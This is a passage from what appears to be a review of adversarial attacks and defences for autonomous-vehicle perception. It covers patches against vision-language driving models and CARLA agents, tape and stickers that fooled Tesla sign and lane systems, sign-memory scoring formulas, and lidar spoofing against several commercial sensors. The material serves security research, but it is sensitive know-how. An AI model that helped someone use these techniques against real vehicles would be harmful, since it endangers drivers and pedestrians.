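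The study offers some evidence that errors cluster in consecutive frames more than they would by chance. Fernandez and colleagues took 8 to 12 frames per approach, half a second apart, and the longest run of frames in which the attack succeeded averaged between 6.2 and 7.8. If the attack had succeeded independently in each of ten frames with a probability of 75%, the longest run would have averaged only about five. Part of the clustering arose because the patches worked best at medium distances.

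The timing of the billboard test is puzzling. The patch is visible over the last 80 metres, which a car at 85 kilometres per hour covers in 3.4 seconds, long enough for only seven frames at that spacing. Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that requiring several frames to agree would not stop the attack, but they did not test such a filter.

Under attack, LeapVAD's descriptions mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, but it recommended accelerating in 68.4%. In at least 16.6% of frames, therefore, it recommended accelerating even though its description mentioned the pedestrian. A defence that restored only the description would not have helped in those frames.

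Other attacks on such models have been tested only on single images. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes tests on the first frame of each of 1,000 driving scenes, and *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses simulated images from CARLA to score Dolphins on perception, prediction and planning. Neither set of tests can show whether the car would recover a moment later.

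### Rules that overrule the model

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition for complete driving programs, called agents. All agents receive sensor data and send commands through the same interface, so researchers can run the same attack on different agents. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. They assumed the attacker knows an agent's neural network completely but not its other software.

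For each attack, they drove the agent past the chosen place several times to collect images, computed a patch from them, and loaded it into CARLA for the test drive. One type of patch was meant to stop the car and the other to steer it out of its lane. Some of the networks predict waypoints, a series of positions for the car to drive through, instead of producing pedal and steering commands directly. For these networks, the stopping patch made the waypoints bunch up close to the car.

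The stopping patches worked on all three agents. For TCP, Wong and colleagues also tried a patch of random noise and a patch computed without allowing for how CARLA changes colours. Neither stopped the car, and three repetitions gave the same results. The random-noise control suggests that the car stopped because of the optimised pattern, not simply an unfamiliar object.

The steering patches misled the networks of TCP and NEAT but still failed. Both agents follow a route marked by GPS positions. If the network's waypoints point too far away from the next position, a rule overrides them and steers the car towards that position. When Wong and colleagues switched off this rule in TCP, the patch made the car leave its lane.

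The patch failed against NEAT even without the GPS rule, probably because of the controller that converts waypoints into steering. But the controller did not fully protect the car, which left its lane when Wong and colleagues replaced the network's output with a constant false direction and kept the rule off. They estimate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

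The designers of these agents added the rule to correct ordinary mistakes, so it provided some protection against attacks without extra work. It checks only direction, though, and stopping without reason in moving traffic is also dangerous. An attacker who knew the rule could also aim for a smaller deviation that stays within its limits, which Wong and colleagues leave to future work.

The experiment was small, with one location for the stopping attack and two for steering, all in the same town. Wong and colleagues switched off CARLA's lighting on the patches, which made them easier to optimise but less realistic. They propose a new leaderboard where some teams would submit attacks and others would submit more robust agents. CARLA's common interface would make this fairly easy to run, but the scores would still need checking against printed patches.

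### From robot cars to an Audi

A real vehicle adds camera noise, processing delays and imperfect steering, but crashing one is expensive, so researchers often use small robots. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports tests on two, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, and its main measurements come from the Yahboom. The robot follows a track at 1 to 2 metres per second, using a neural network that picks a point on the road to steer towards. The researchers made ten runs per attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack.

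The only physical attack used a projector to cast false lane lines onto the track. It changed the steering by an average of 0.27 on the robot's own scale, compared with 0.02 in normal driving. A simple digital attack that altered the camera image had the same average effect. The researchers measured steering but not the robot's path, so the results do not show how often it left its lane.

A stronger digital attack, PGD, changed the steering by 0.42, but this figure is hard to interpret because the robot's own computer had to calculate the attack while driving. This increased processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by more than two thirds, a slowdown that a printed patch would not cause.

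The researchers also slowed the robot's software without altering any images. The frame rate fell by about 75%, but the steering changed by only 0.07. A defence that caused the same delay could do more harm in a car, which at 30 miles per hour travels roughly 7 to 13 times as far as the robot in that time. The researchers did not test any defences.

*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that connects the CARLA simulator to physical vehicles. Its top layer sets up the attack and the test, its middle layer runs the simulation, and its bottom layer passes the simulator's control commands to a real vehicle in a matching physical setting. Users can start with software alone, then add hardware such as a driving cockpit, and finally a vehicle.

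The platform includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks, the driving systems Apollo and OpenPilot, and 22 driving or perception models. It supports two small laboratory vehicles and five commercial ones, including Teslas. It can also record drivers' eye movements and brain activity, and count how often they take control.

This is a much wider range than the other studies cover, but Liu and colleagues report no results for any attack or defence. They also do not compare the same attack in the simulator and on a vehicle, so the benefit of connecting the two remains unknown. If a vehicle only follows commands calculated from simulated images, the test covers its brakes and steering but not whether a printed patch fools its camera.

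A test on a full-sized car can still be unrealistic. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran three path-prediction models on an Audi Q8 at real junctions in Ingolstadt. For safety, the predictions never reached the car's controls, so the test was not closed-loop.

The attack altered the list of 97 numbers that describes the car, its lane and nearby traffic after the sensing stage, so it did not change anything in the street either. Changes of at most 0.05 to each number moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres. But the attack could also alter entries that should be whole numbers, such as an object's type, so some altered lists could never come from a real scene.

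### Defences and their side effects

None of these driving tests includes the defences from the image benchmarks of Zheng and colleagues. Closed-loop tests have generally neglected defences, but *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) is an early exception. It describes a defence that accounts for uncertainty in the lane model's predictions. The researchers ran OpenPilot in a simulator at 20 metres per second, with a patch on the road. The undefended car drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave its lane. The patch also affected the defended car, but considerably less.

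Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested OpenPilot more broadly in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They examined whether ordinary safety measures would prevent an accident after a patch had misled the neural network, and did not evaluate methods for cleaning images. To reproduce a patch's effect, they added errors of a size reported in earlier attacks directly to the network's output.

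One type of error made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 metres further away than it was, and another changed the predicted curve of the road by 3%. The simulated car approached slower traffic at 50 miles per hour in six situations, such as another car cutting in. Without safety measures, every attacked run ended in a collision or a lane departure. The table shows the share of these accidents that each measure prevented. Each figure is based on about 120 runs.

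| Safety measure | Distance error | Steering error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Emergency braking with the misled data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Learned backup controller | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

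Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by the distance error when it used an independent sensor, but only a fifth of them when it did not. The sensor was assumed to be reliable, so the result shows the benefit of an independent measurement but not how well any particular radar or lidar would perform. Emergency braking also prevented some lane departures, because the misled car often accelerated towards the one in front and the brakes stopped it before it left its lane.

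Safety measures can also interfere with each other. When both errors occurred together, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but adding command limits and emergency braking reduced this to 51.7%. Emergency braking had the highest priority, so it overrode a driver who might have steered back into the lane. Testing each measure separately would have missed this conflict.

The learned backup controller took over when its own commands differed too much from OpenPilot's, and Chen and colleagues gave it correct sensor data. Under the distance error, it reduced collisions with the car ahead from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but lane departures rose from 17.5% to 65.8%. Counting only collisions with the car ahead would therefore overstate how well the controller worked.

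The driver's performance depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. Under the steering error, drivers who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, and those who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. The simulated driver also always reacted, which is optimistic for someone who has come to rely on driver assistance.

These tests reveal less about needless braking than about any other side effect. Chen and colleagues ran the safety measures only under attack, so their results do not show how often the measures would interrupt normal driving. Even without an attack, OpenPilot braked harshly, in one case slowing from 21.7 to 9.6 metres per second in 4.7 seconds, and it crashed in 12 of 120 runs. In three of the six situations, it also came close enough to the car ahead, on average, to set off a collision warning. The safety measures would therefore probably intervene in some runs without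 an attack, and only a test could show which interventions were unnecessary.

A defence that processes images could cause needless braking more directly. For example, the randomisation defence that Chen and colleagues tested separately on recorded video could make a distant car seem 24 metres closer than it was. A car travelling at 50 miles per hour, 70 metres behind one travelling at 30, would take 7.8 seconds to reach it.

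The emergency braking rule in the OpenPilot simulations applies 90% of full braking when the estimated time to a collision falls below a threshold, which is the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. In this case the threshold is about 5.9 seconds. If the brakes rely on the defended camera, the gap appears to be 46 metres and the estimated time to a collision is 5.1 seconds, so the car would brake hard on an open road. A system-level test of a defence would therefore need to include drives without an attack and count how often the car brakes when the undefended system would not.

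## Tests on cars sold to the public

In most of the driving tests so far, the researchers could read the system's output frame by frame and change its code. The owner of a car bought from a dealer can do neither. The dashboard may show a stop sign or a speed limit, but it doesn't show what the detector reported in each frame. Outsiders therefore usually rely on transfer attacks.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics supplier, describe what they believe was the first successful attack of this kind. They altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different number. They displayed about 1,500 designs on a television screen in front of a camera and kept roughly 100 that fooled a second classifier from over 90% of the viewpoints. They printed some of these and drove a car past them on a test track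 at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour, recording the car's readings from its internal data network.

About 40% of the printed signs worked, and those that did worked on almost every lap. An arbitrary adversarial sign would probably do worse, because these had passed a strict selection. Most of the signs that had fooled the second classifier failed against the car, which shows how poorly success against one model predicts success against another. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car displayed no sign at all, but a test of hiding attacks would count that as a success.

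Researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas read the number as 85. One of the cars could take its cruise control speed from the sign, and it began to accelerate before the researchers braked. This apparently worked only with the first version of that feature, and only after the driver had double-tapped a lever. A 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera did not appear susceptible, though McAfee calls this testing very limited. Mobileye replied that autonomous vehicles "will not rely on sensing alone" and would also use data such as crowd-sourced maps (Fortune, 2020).

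Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, put three small stickers on a road to lead a Tesla Model S 75 into the wrong lane, according to CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*. MIT Technology Review reported that Tesla called the attack unrealistic, and Morgulis and colleagues said the laboratory had not yet shown it in real driving conditions. *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera* (2021) describes an early appearing attack, in which a sign projected from a drone made a commercial driver-warning device report a traffic sign.

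A successful attack on one car shows that a product can be fooled, but not how common the weakness is, because other car models may have different cameras, detectors or rules for using what they detect.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

A study presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2025 tested published attacks on four car models. Its lead author, Ningfei Wang, had also led the simulated stop sign tests, which used the same three attacks. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, described the study as the first large-scale evaluation of traffic sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands. The researchers estimate that their test set-up covers at least 33.2% of the commercial sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

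The researchers tested RP2, SIB and FTE as hiding attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They computed the patterns on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, because the cars' own detectors were unknown. They tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, with three drives towards the sign for each. The attack succeeded on a drive if the car's display did not show the sign.

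Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded. Both were against the stop sign function of the same car, and both hid the sign in all three runs. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6%, mostly against research models.

The average of 6.67% therefore describes none of the four cars. Three resisted every pattern tested. Two patterns defeated one of the fourth car's functions every time, but three runs are too few to establish that a pattern always works. Other cars of that model with the same software would probably share the weakness, so an attacker could find a working pattern on one car and use it against the rest. The harm on an ordinary road would then depend on how many passing cars were of that model.

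The UC Irvine announcement claims more than these results support. It describes stickers that confuse self-driving vehicles and cause "potentially dangerous driving behavior", but the test used ordinary consumer cars, the attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations, and the researchers recorded what the display showed, not how the car drove.

### A memory for signs

The success rate is probably low partly because attacks transfer poorly between research models and commercial ones. Another likely cause is what the researchers call spatial memorization, which they found in the software of three of the four cars. Once the system has detected a sign, it remembers the sign until the car no longer needs to react to it, for example because the car has passed it.

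This differs from the trackers in the simulated tests, which drop an object after a set number of missed frames. To tell the two apart, a tester can let the car register a sign, cover or remove it, and watch the display. A tracker that allows 40 missed frames at 20 frames per second will drop the sign after two seconds, even if the car is standing still. A memory tied to the sign's position will keep the sign on the display until the car drives past that position.

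Such a memory is useful in ordinary driving, because a lorry may block the view of a sign, and a stop sign often leaves the camera's field of view before the car reaches the line. But it also means that a single detection, right or wrong, can persist for the rest of the approach.

It also makes failed attacks hard to interpret. If the display shows the stop sign throughout, the detector may have recognised the sign in every frame despite the adversarial pattern, or it may have recognised the sign briefly at 40 metres and missed it from then on. The difference matters to anyone trying to improve the detector, but an outsider cannot tell from the display which happened.

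### Scoring a whole approach

To account for the memory, the researchers defined two metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. In simplified form, the calculation divides the car's approach into m segments, each long enough for the system to detect a sign and store it. The attack succeeds in segment i with probability xᵢ.

A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, because one detection is enough to put the sign into memory. If the segments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

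SysHA = x₁ · x₂ · … · xₘ

An appearing attack has to succeed only once. It fails only if it fails in every segment, so:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − x₁) · (1 − x₂) · … · (1 − xₘ)

If the probability of fooling the detector is the same value x in each of m segments, a hiding attack succeeds with probability xᵐ and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With five segments and x = 0.5, the hiding attack succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and the appearing attack in 96.9%, although both are equally likely to fool the detector in any one segment.

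The researchers also reproduced the three hiding attacks on research models and scored them both ways.

| Attack | Usual attack success rate | Rate allowing for sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The attacks rank in the same order, but the gaps between them change. SIB is about one and a half times as successful as RP2 by the usual score, but nearly seven times as successful with memory, because a small weakness in each segment compounds over the approach. Applying the simple formula with five equal segments to the usual rates would give 5.9%, 50.1% and 2.4%, which is fairly close to the rates with memory for RP2 and SIB.

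The new scores are still predictions, because they combine a model's errors with an assumed memory. A car with a shorter memory or a different rule for accepting a detection would give different results. But the scores explain how an attack that fools a detector more than half the time could still fail almost every time to hide a sign from a car.

### Unequal benefits for defences

The same formulas apply to defences, most of which reduce x but not to zero. The table shows the effect on a car with five independent segments.

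| Attack success in each segment | Hiding attack succeeds on the approach | Appearing attack succeeds on the approach |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 7.8% | 99.0% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 83.2% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 41.0% |
| 2% | under 0.1% | 9.6% |

A defence that cuts x from 90% to 60% looks mediocre at the component level. In this car it would reduce successful hiding attacks from 59% of approaches to 8%, but appearing attacks would still succeed in 99%. Bringing appearing attacks below 10% would require reducing x to about 2%. Developers who test only hiding attacks could therefore conclude that a weak defence is good enough for a car with sign memory, even though false signs would still fool the car almost every time.

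The car's memory also affects how serious a defence's own mistakes are. If the defence occasionally erases part of a genuine sign, the car has other chances to detect it, but the car may keep a false sign in memory after a single false detection. Average precision (AP) does not measure how long the car will act on each kind of error.

These figures depend on the assumption that segments are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for single frames in the simulated tests. If a pattern works either in all five segments or in none, both system-level rates equal x. The defence in the example would then reduce the success rate of both hiding and appearing attacks from 90% to 60%. Compared with the independent case, it would help much less against hiding attacks and much more against appearing attacks.

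Dependence can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a pattern always works in the three nearest segments and never in the two furthest. Its average success is again 60%, but it would always fail as a hiding attack, because the car would already have stored the sign in the furthest segments, and always succeed as an appearing attack. An average x of 60% is therefore compatible with a hiding rate anywhere from 0% to 60% and an appearing rate from 60% to 100%.

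Even if success in one segment isn't independent of success in the others, a hiding attack can't succeed more often overall than it does in its worst segment, and an appearing attack can't succeed less often overall than it does in its best. So if the two attacks are equally successful in each segment, hiding is never easier than appearing in a car with this kind of memory. Real attacks of the two types may differ in how well they fool the detector.

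The road tests give some reason to expect strong dependence between segments. Both successful combinations in the NDSS study worked in all three runs, and the signs that fooled Harman's test car did so on almost every lap. But repeated runs can't show whether the segments are dependent, because a pattern that is very effective in every segment would succeed consistently even if they were independent. Measuring the dependence would require the detector's output for every frame of many approaches, which the cars in these tests did not provide.

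### False signs on two newer cars

Wang said in the UC Irvine announcement that sign memory makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected". In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since tested appearing attacks on production cars from two leading brands. Two members of the NDSS team took part, so these tests are not an independent confirmation.

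DiffSign, the method developed by Ma and colleagues, uses a diffusion model to generate a picture from a text description. It optimises the picture so that detectors report a traffic sign, while keeping it looking like a logo or graffiti. An attacker could put the picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign. Ma and colleagues computed the pictures on public models and used them against the two cars as transfer attacks.

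The researchers drove each scenario ten times and cleared the car's sign memory between drives, so that a sign remembered from the previous drive would not count as a success. The attack succeeded in 97% of drives across two types of sign and several positions. The memory formula predicts a similar rate, 96.9%, for a fairly unreliable pattern that has a 50% chance of fooling the car in each of five independent segments.

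Memory is only one possible reason for the large difference from the 6.67% for hiding attacks. DiffSign is also a stronger attack. In physical tests under varied distances, angles and light, its average success rate was 83.3%, about 4.9 times that of SIB. The cars and sign positions may also have differed. A cleaner comparison would use one method to compute both a hiding and an appearing pattern, then test both on the same car.

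Tests of appearing attacks also need to check whether people see the attack as a real sign. An ordinary printed stop sign would also trigger the car, with no optimisation. In a user study by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants judged pictures from NDD, an earlier text-to-image attack, to be normal traffic signs. Such a picture is closer to a forged sign than to an adversarial pattern, and a defence that looks for unusual texture is unlikely to reject it. The car would need other evidence, such as a map that shows no stop sign at that place.

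Ma and colleagues report that DiffSign caused unnecessary emergency stops in every run of a separate, simulated system-level evaluation, while the earlier attacks caused none. The 97% figure for the two production cars refers to sign recognition, so it does not show how often either car would have braked.

### A rooftop at five miles per hour

The NDSS researchers drove their cars at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop, on sunny days between 1 and 4 pm. They used a light meter to keep the brightness between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. These limits make the runs easier to compare, but leave out night, rain, low sun and the speeds at which a missed sign is most dangerous.

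The low speed may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would on a road. A car takes about 20 seconds to cover 45 metres at 5 miles per hour, compared with 3.4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. At the lower speed, the camera records six times as many frames over the same distance, which gives the system more chances to detect the sign and store it. The extra frames would help the attacker in an appearing attack.

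Testing on a rooftop also isolates the camera's perception from map data, since a map is unlikely to list a stop sign there. On a public road, a car with map data might still show a stop sign that an attack has hidden from the camera, or reject a false one.

The researchers did not reveal which cars they tested. They listed five models, one of which is a decoy. Concealing the models protects owners from an attack that a maker may not have fixed, but it prevents other groups from repeating the test on the same car or checking whether a software update fixed the problem.

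Using the dashboard display as the outcome is a more basic limitation, because a wrong symbol there can lead to anything from no effect to sudden acceleration. Some cars only show the sign to the driver, while others may use it to set their speed. McAfee's tape changed how the car drove only when the driver had activated a particular cruise control feature.

Outside researchers can measure how a production car behaves without access to its software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes tests of a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ at Mcity, a test track in Michigan. The researchers fitted a precise positioning system to the tested car and used a moving platform carrying a dummy car as the other vehicle. Each scenario began when the distance and relative speed reached set values, and cameras recorded the tested car until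 it stopped.

These tests did not include an adversarial attack, and they were meant to show that the method works on real vehicles, not to produce comprehensive results. But the same equipment could be used to test adversarial patches. A dummy car could carry the patch on its rear, and the positioning data would show when the vehicle under test began to brake and where it stopped.

None of these attack studies used a robotaxi. Their results are weak evidence of how one would respond, because robotaxis such as Waymo's combine cameras with lidar, radar and detailed maps. Outsiders can hail a ride in a robotaxi, but they can't buy one, test it on a closed track or choose its software version.

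### Why outsiders cannot test a defence

A researcher can attack a car with closed software by printing a pattern, placing it beside the road, driving past and reading the display. But a defence usually has to run inside the car. To clean the images, a researcher would have to intercept each frame between the camera and the detector, alter it and pass it on without noticeable delay. Adversarial training requires the maker's network and the means to retrain it, and a consistency check requires the detector's output before the memory and other rules have changed it.

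Even reading these signals is difficult. Morgulis and colleagues had no access to the video that their car's recognition system used, so they filmed the drives with a separate dashboard camera. According to the abstract in Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, Keen Security Lab gained full control of a Tesla's Autopilot computer, but only for one software version. Tesla later said it had fixed the vulnerability that let the lab take over the steering. A research group can hardly rely on vulnerabilities that the manufacturer is trying to fix, and driving with altered safety software would add risks.

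Open systems avoid this problem. Because OpenPilot's control software is public, Chen and colleagues could combine it with emergency braking and other safety measures. But their results can't show how much the same measures would help in a closed car with a different detector and its own sign memory.

Tests on production cars measure the attack success rate only for the car as sold. Calculating a defence's benefit requires the rates for the same car with and without the defence. A car may resist a patch because it has a deliberate defence, or only because the patch does not transfer to its detector. McAfee's comparison of older and newer Mobileye cameras comes closest to a before-and-after test, but Mobileye may have changed many things between the two versions, and an outsider cannot tell which change made the tape stop working.

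## Tests of defences for lidar and other sensors

Outsiders can rarely get access to the detector inside a car, but they can buy a lidar and test it on a bench. Some commercial lidars have built-in features that happen to work as defences, so researchers can measure how well those defences work. These tests matter for robotaxis such as Waymo's, which rely on lidar, since nearly all the benchmarks and road tests so far used only ordinary cameras.

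A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections. The distance to the reflecting surface is:

d = c · Δt / 2

Here c is the speed of light and Δt is the delay, which is halved because the light travels to the object and back. An error of 10 nanoseconds in the delay moves the measured point by 1.5 metres. Together, the points form a point cloud, which a neural network searches for cars and pedestrians.

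In a spoofing attack, an attacker fires laser pulses at the lidar, which registers them as reflections. By controlling the timing of the pulses, the attacker can inject points at chosen distances to create a car that isn't there. The attacker can also displace a real car's points until the detector misses it. These injection and removal attacks are the lidar versions of appearing and hiding attacks.

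### Nine lidars instead of one

Most researchers who published lidar attacks had tested them on a single device, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023; published at NDSS 2024), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied nine lidars, three older and six newer.

Many newer lidars use timing randomisation, which means they vary when they fire. An attacker then can't predict when a false pulse should arrive. Others use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in a recognisable pattern, such as a pair with a particular gap, and rejecting returns that don't match. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other, not for security.

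The table shows how many points the researchers could inject or remove on seven of the devices. The lidars differ in resolution, so the counts show what an attacker can do to each device but should not be used to rank them.

| Lidar | Relevant feature | False points injected | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
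| Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | about 206,000 |
| OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | 28 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

The OS1-32 looks the safest because the researchers had no laser suited to its unusual wavelength. Its low count is therefore not evidence of a strong defence.

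Earlier injection attacks depended on placing false points in a chosen pattern, such as the shape of a car's rear. Of these seven lidars, only the VLP-16 allowed that. On the VLP-32c, false points appeared in pairs at the same distance, and on the newer devices the attacker could not control the pattern.

Earlier papers had also assumed that an attacker could inject only about 200 points and so would have to exploit a weakness in the detector. Faking a complete car close ahead takes about 2,000 points. With better optics and electronics, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 into the VLP-16. Earlier research had therefore underestimated what an attacker could do to the VLP-16, though it had overestimated the attacker's control over the other lidars.

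### A defence that depends on the detector

Sato and colleagues estimated the benefit of timing randomisation by adding the errors they had measured to simulated false cars and running five detectors on the results. The detectors reported the false car in 80 to 100% of trials without randomisation. With randomisation, the average fell to between 16 and 34%, depending on the detector.

These five detectors were all trained on the same dataset. When the researchers changed only the training data for one of them, PointPillars, the benefit varied greatly.

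| Training data | Injection success without randomisation | Average success with randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The models trained on the Lyft and nuScenes data could recognise a car from as few as ten points. This helps them detect a real car mostly hidden by a lorry, but it also lets a few scattered false points produce a detection. The same models were harder to fool with removal attacks. A lidar defence's success rate therefore means little unless the detector and its training data are known.

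By contrast, fingerprinting at the level found in the XT32 reduced the success of injection attacks by only 3% on average, but that of removal attacks by 63%. Sato and colleagues simulated a car controlled by the Apollo software driving towards a stationary one at 40 kilometres per hour. When the removal attack began at least 18 metres away, the car crashed in all ten runs with the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios, but in none with the XT32. The attack could still hide a car from the detector in up to 32% of component-level trials with the XT32, but probably not for long enough to defeat the tracker.

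### Fingerprinting under an adaptive attack

The XT32's perfect record was against an attack that ignored its fingerprinting. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025), by many of the same researchers, presents an attack that takes the fingerprinting into account. It assumes the attacker partly knows when the lidar scans in each direction. Within an area large enough to cover most road objects, the new attack removed 96% of the XT32's points, compared with at most about 20% for the old one. Outdoors, it hid a parked car 12 metres away with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds.

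Fingerprinting still makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs more equipment and information. But the crash-free simulation no longer shows that an XT32 would protect a car from a well-prepared attacker. The researchers did not repeat the collision test with the new attack.

The researchers also attacked lidars on a car driving at up to 60 kilometres per hour, using a roadside device that tracked the car from about 110 metres away. The target was a pedestrian standing beside the lane. Against the Horizon, a lidar with timing randomisation, the older removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, which the researchers give as the braking distance at 60 kilometres per hour, excluding reaction time. With no attack, the detector always found the pedestrian from 10 to 40 metres away, so the attack caused the failures in that range.

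The evidence is weaker for the AT128, a lidar with fingerprinting. At 60 kilometres per hour, the new attack succeeded 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance without any attack. If success means that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack made no visible difference there. The effect is clear between 50 and 70 metres, where the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never found them under it.

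In a separate closed-loop test, a vehicle running Autoware crashed into an inflatable car under a removal attack and stopped for a false wall under an injection attack. For safety, it drove at no more than 5 kilometres per hour in the removal test and 15 in the injection test. It carried a VLP-32c lidar, which has neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting. No run combined high speed, a newer lidar and closed-loop control.

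### The attackers that software defences assume

Other defences examine the point cloud after the lidar has produced it. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) introduced two, CARLO and SVF. The researchers assumed an attacker could inject at most 200 points, the most they had achieved on one VLP-16 lidar. A later defence, Shadow-Catcher, checks whether a detected object casts a shadow in the point cloud as a solid object would.

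According to Sato and colleagues, CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher all rely on the attacker being unable to produce a convincing copy of a real object. The stronger spoofer breaks that assumption on the VLP-16, because it can inject enough points for an entire car. This is a good reason to doubt the defences, but the researchers report no detection rates for them against the stronger spoofer.

On newer lidars, an attacker can't create a precise false car, so the more serious threat is an attack that hides real objects from the detector. A defence that inspects detected objects for signs of forgery can't stop this, because the detector reports no object to inspect.

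Removal attacks scatter points at random over the affected area. Both groups led by Sato suggest detecting the attacks by looking for this noise, and the 2025 paper recommends that the car then slow down. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) tries to recover the scene. It argues that false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud, so its defence uses the full signal the lidar receives. The two positions are compatible, because it is easier to notice that a region is full of noise than to decide which points in it are real. Slowing down is safer than driving on as normal, but it lets an attacker obstruct traffic.

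Lidar also helps many vehicles work out where they are, by matching each scan to earlier ones. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) present an attack on this process in *D-SLAMSpoof*, along with a defence, ISD-SLAM, which compares the result of the matching with the vehicle's motion measured by inertial sensors. They report that ISD-SLAM detects the attack accurately and reduces the error in position. Inertial sensors are a good check on position because a laser can't reach them, but they can't detect that an attack has removed a pedestrian from the scan.

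### Combining sensors as a defence

Combining sensors can fail as a defence, even though an attacker would have to fool all of them at once. The best-known example is the attack by Hallyburton and colleagues, which keeps false lidar points consistent with the camera image. Gupta and Passerone note that it was tested on five models that combine camera and lidar data at three stages of processing. However, the attack requires a chosen pattern of points, which only the VLP-16 allowed in the hardware tests, so it does not show that an attacker could make fusion fail this way on a car with a newer lidar.

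Removal attacks don't need a precise pattern, so they are a more realistic test. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, describes how removing an object from the lidar data could lead to a collision if lidar dominates the fusion, which depends on the driving software. Sato and colleagues call fusion "far from being sufficient as a defense" and cite their crash with the inflatable car. But the only obstacle detector they describe for that vehicle used lidar, so the crash doesn't show whether a camera would have prevented it.

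In *The Heat is On*, presented at NDSS in 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues used heat sources to disrupt thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light. Mean average precision for detecting pedestrians fell by up to 50% with the thermal camera alone and by 45% in models that also used an ordinary camera, so the second camera provided little protection. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) point out a likely weakness at night, when the ordinary image is dark and a simple fusion system may trust the thermal camera alone. They list tests on real automotive systems as an open problem.

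One object can also deceive two sensors. Gupta and Passerone describe patches that hide people from both visible-light and infrared detectors. If two sensors each miss a pedestrian in 30% of trials, both will miss the same pedestrian in 9% of trials if their errors are independent, but in 30% if the errors always coincide. Testing each sensor separately can't show how often both fail together.

A second camera of the same type may not help. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports tests on a commercial stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing two views. Marks on the cover of one lens shifted the distance estimate even though the other view was clean, because the calculation needs both. Training a depth model on scratched images did not neutralise the attack once the researchers re-optimised it for the retrained model.

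### Simulated interference with a camera's signal

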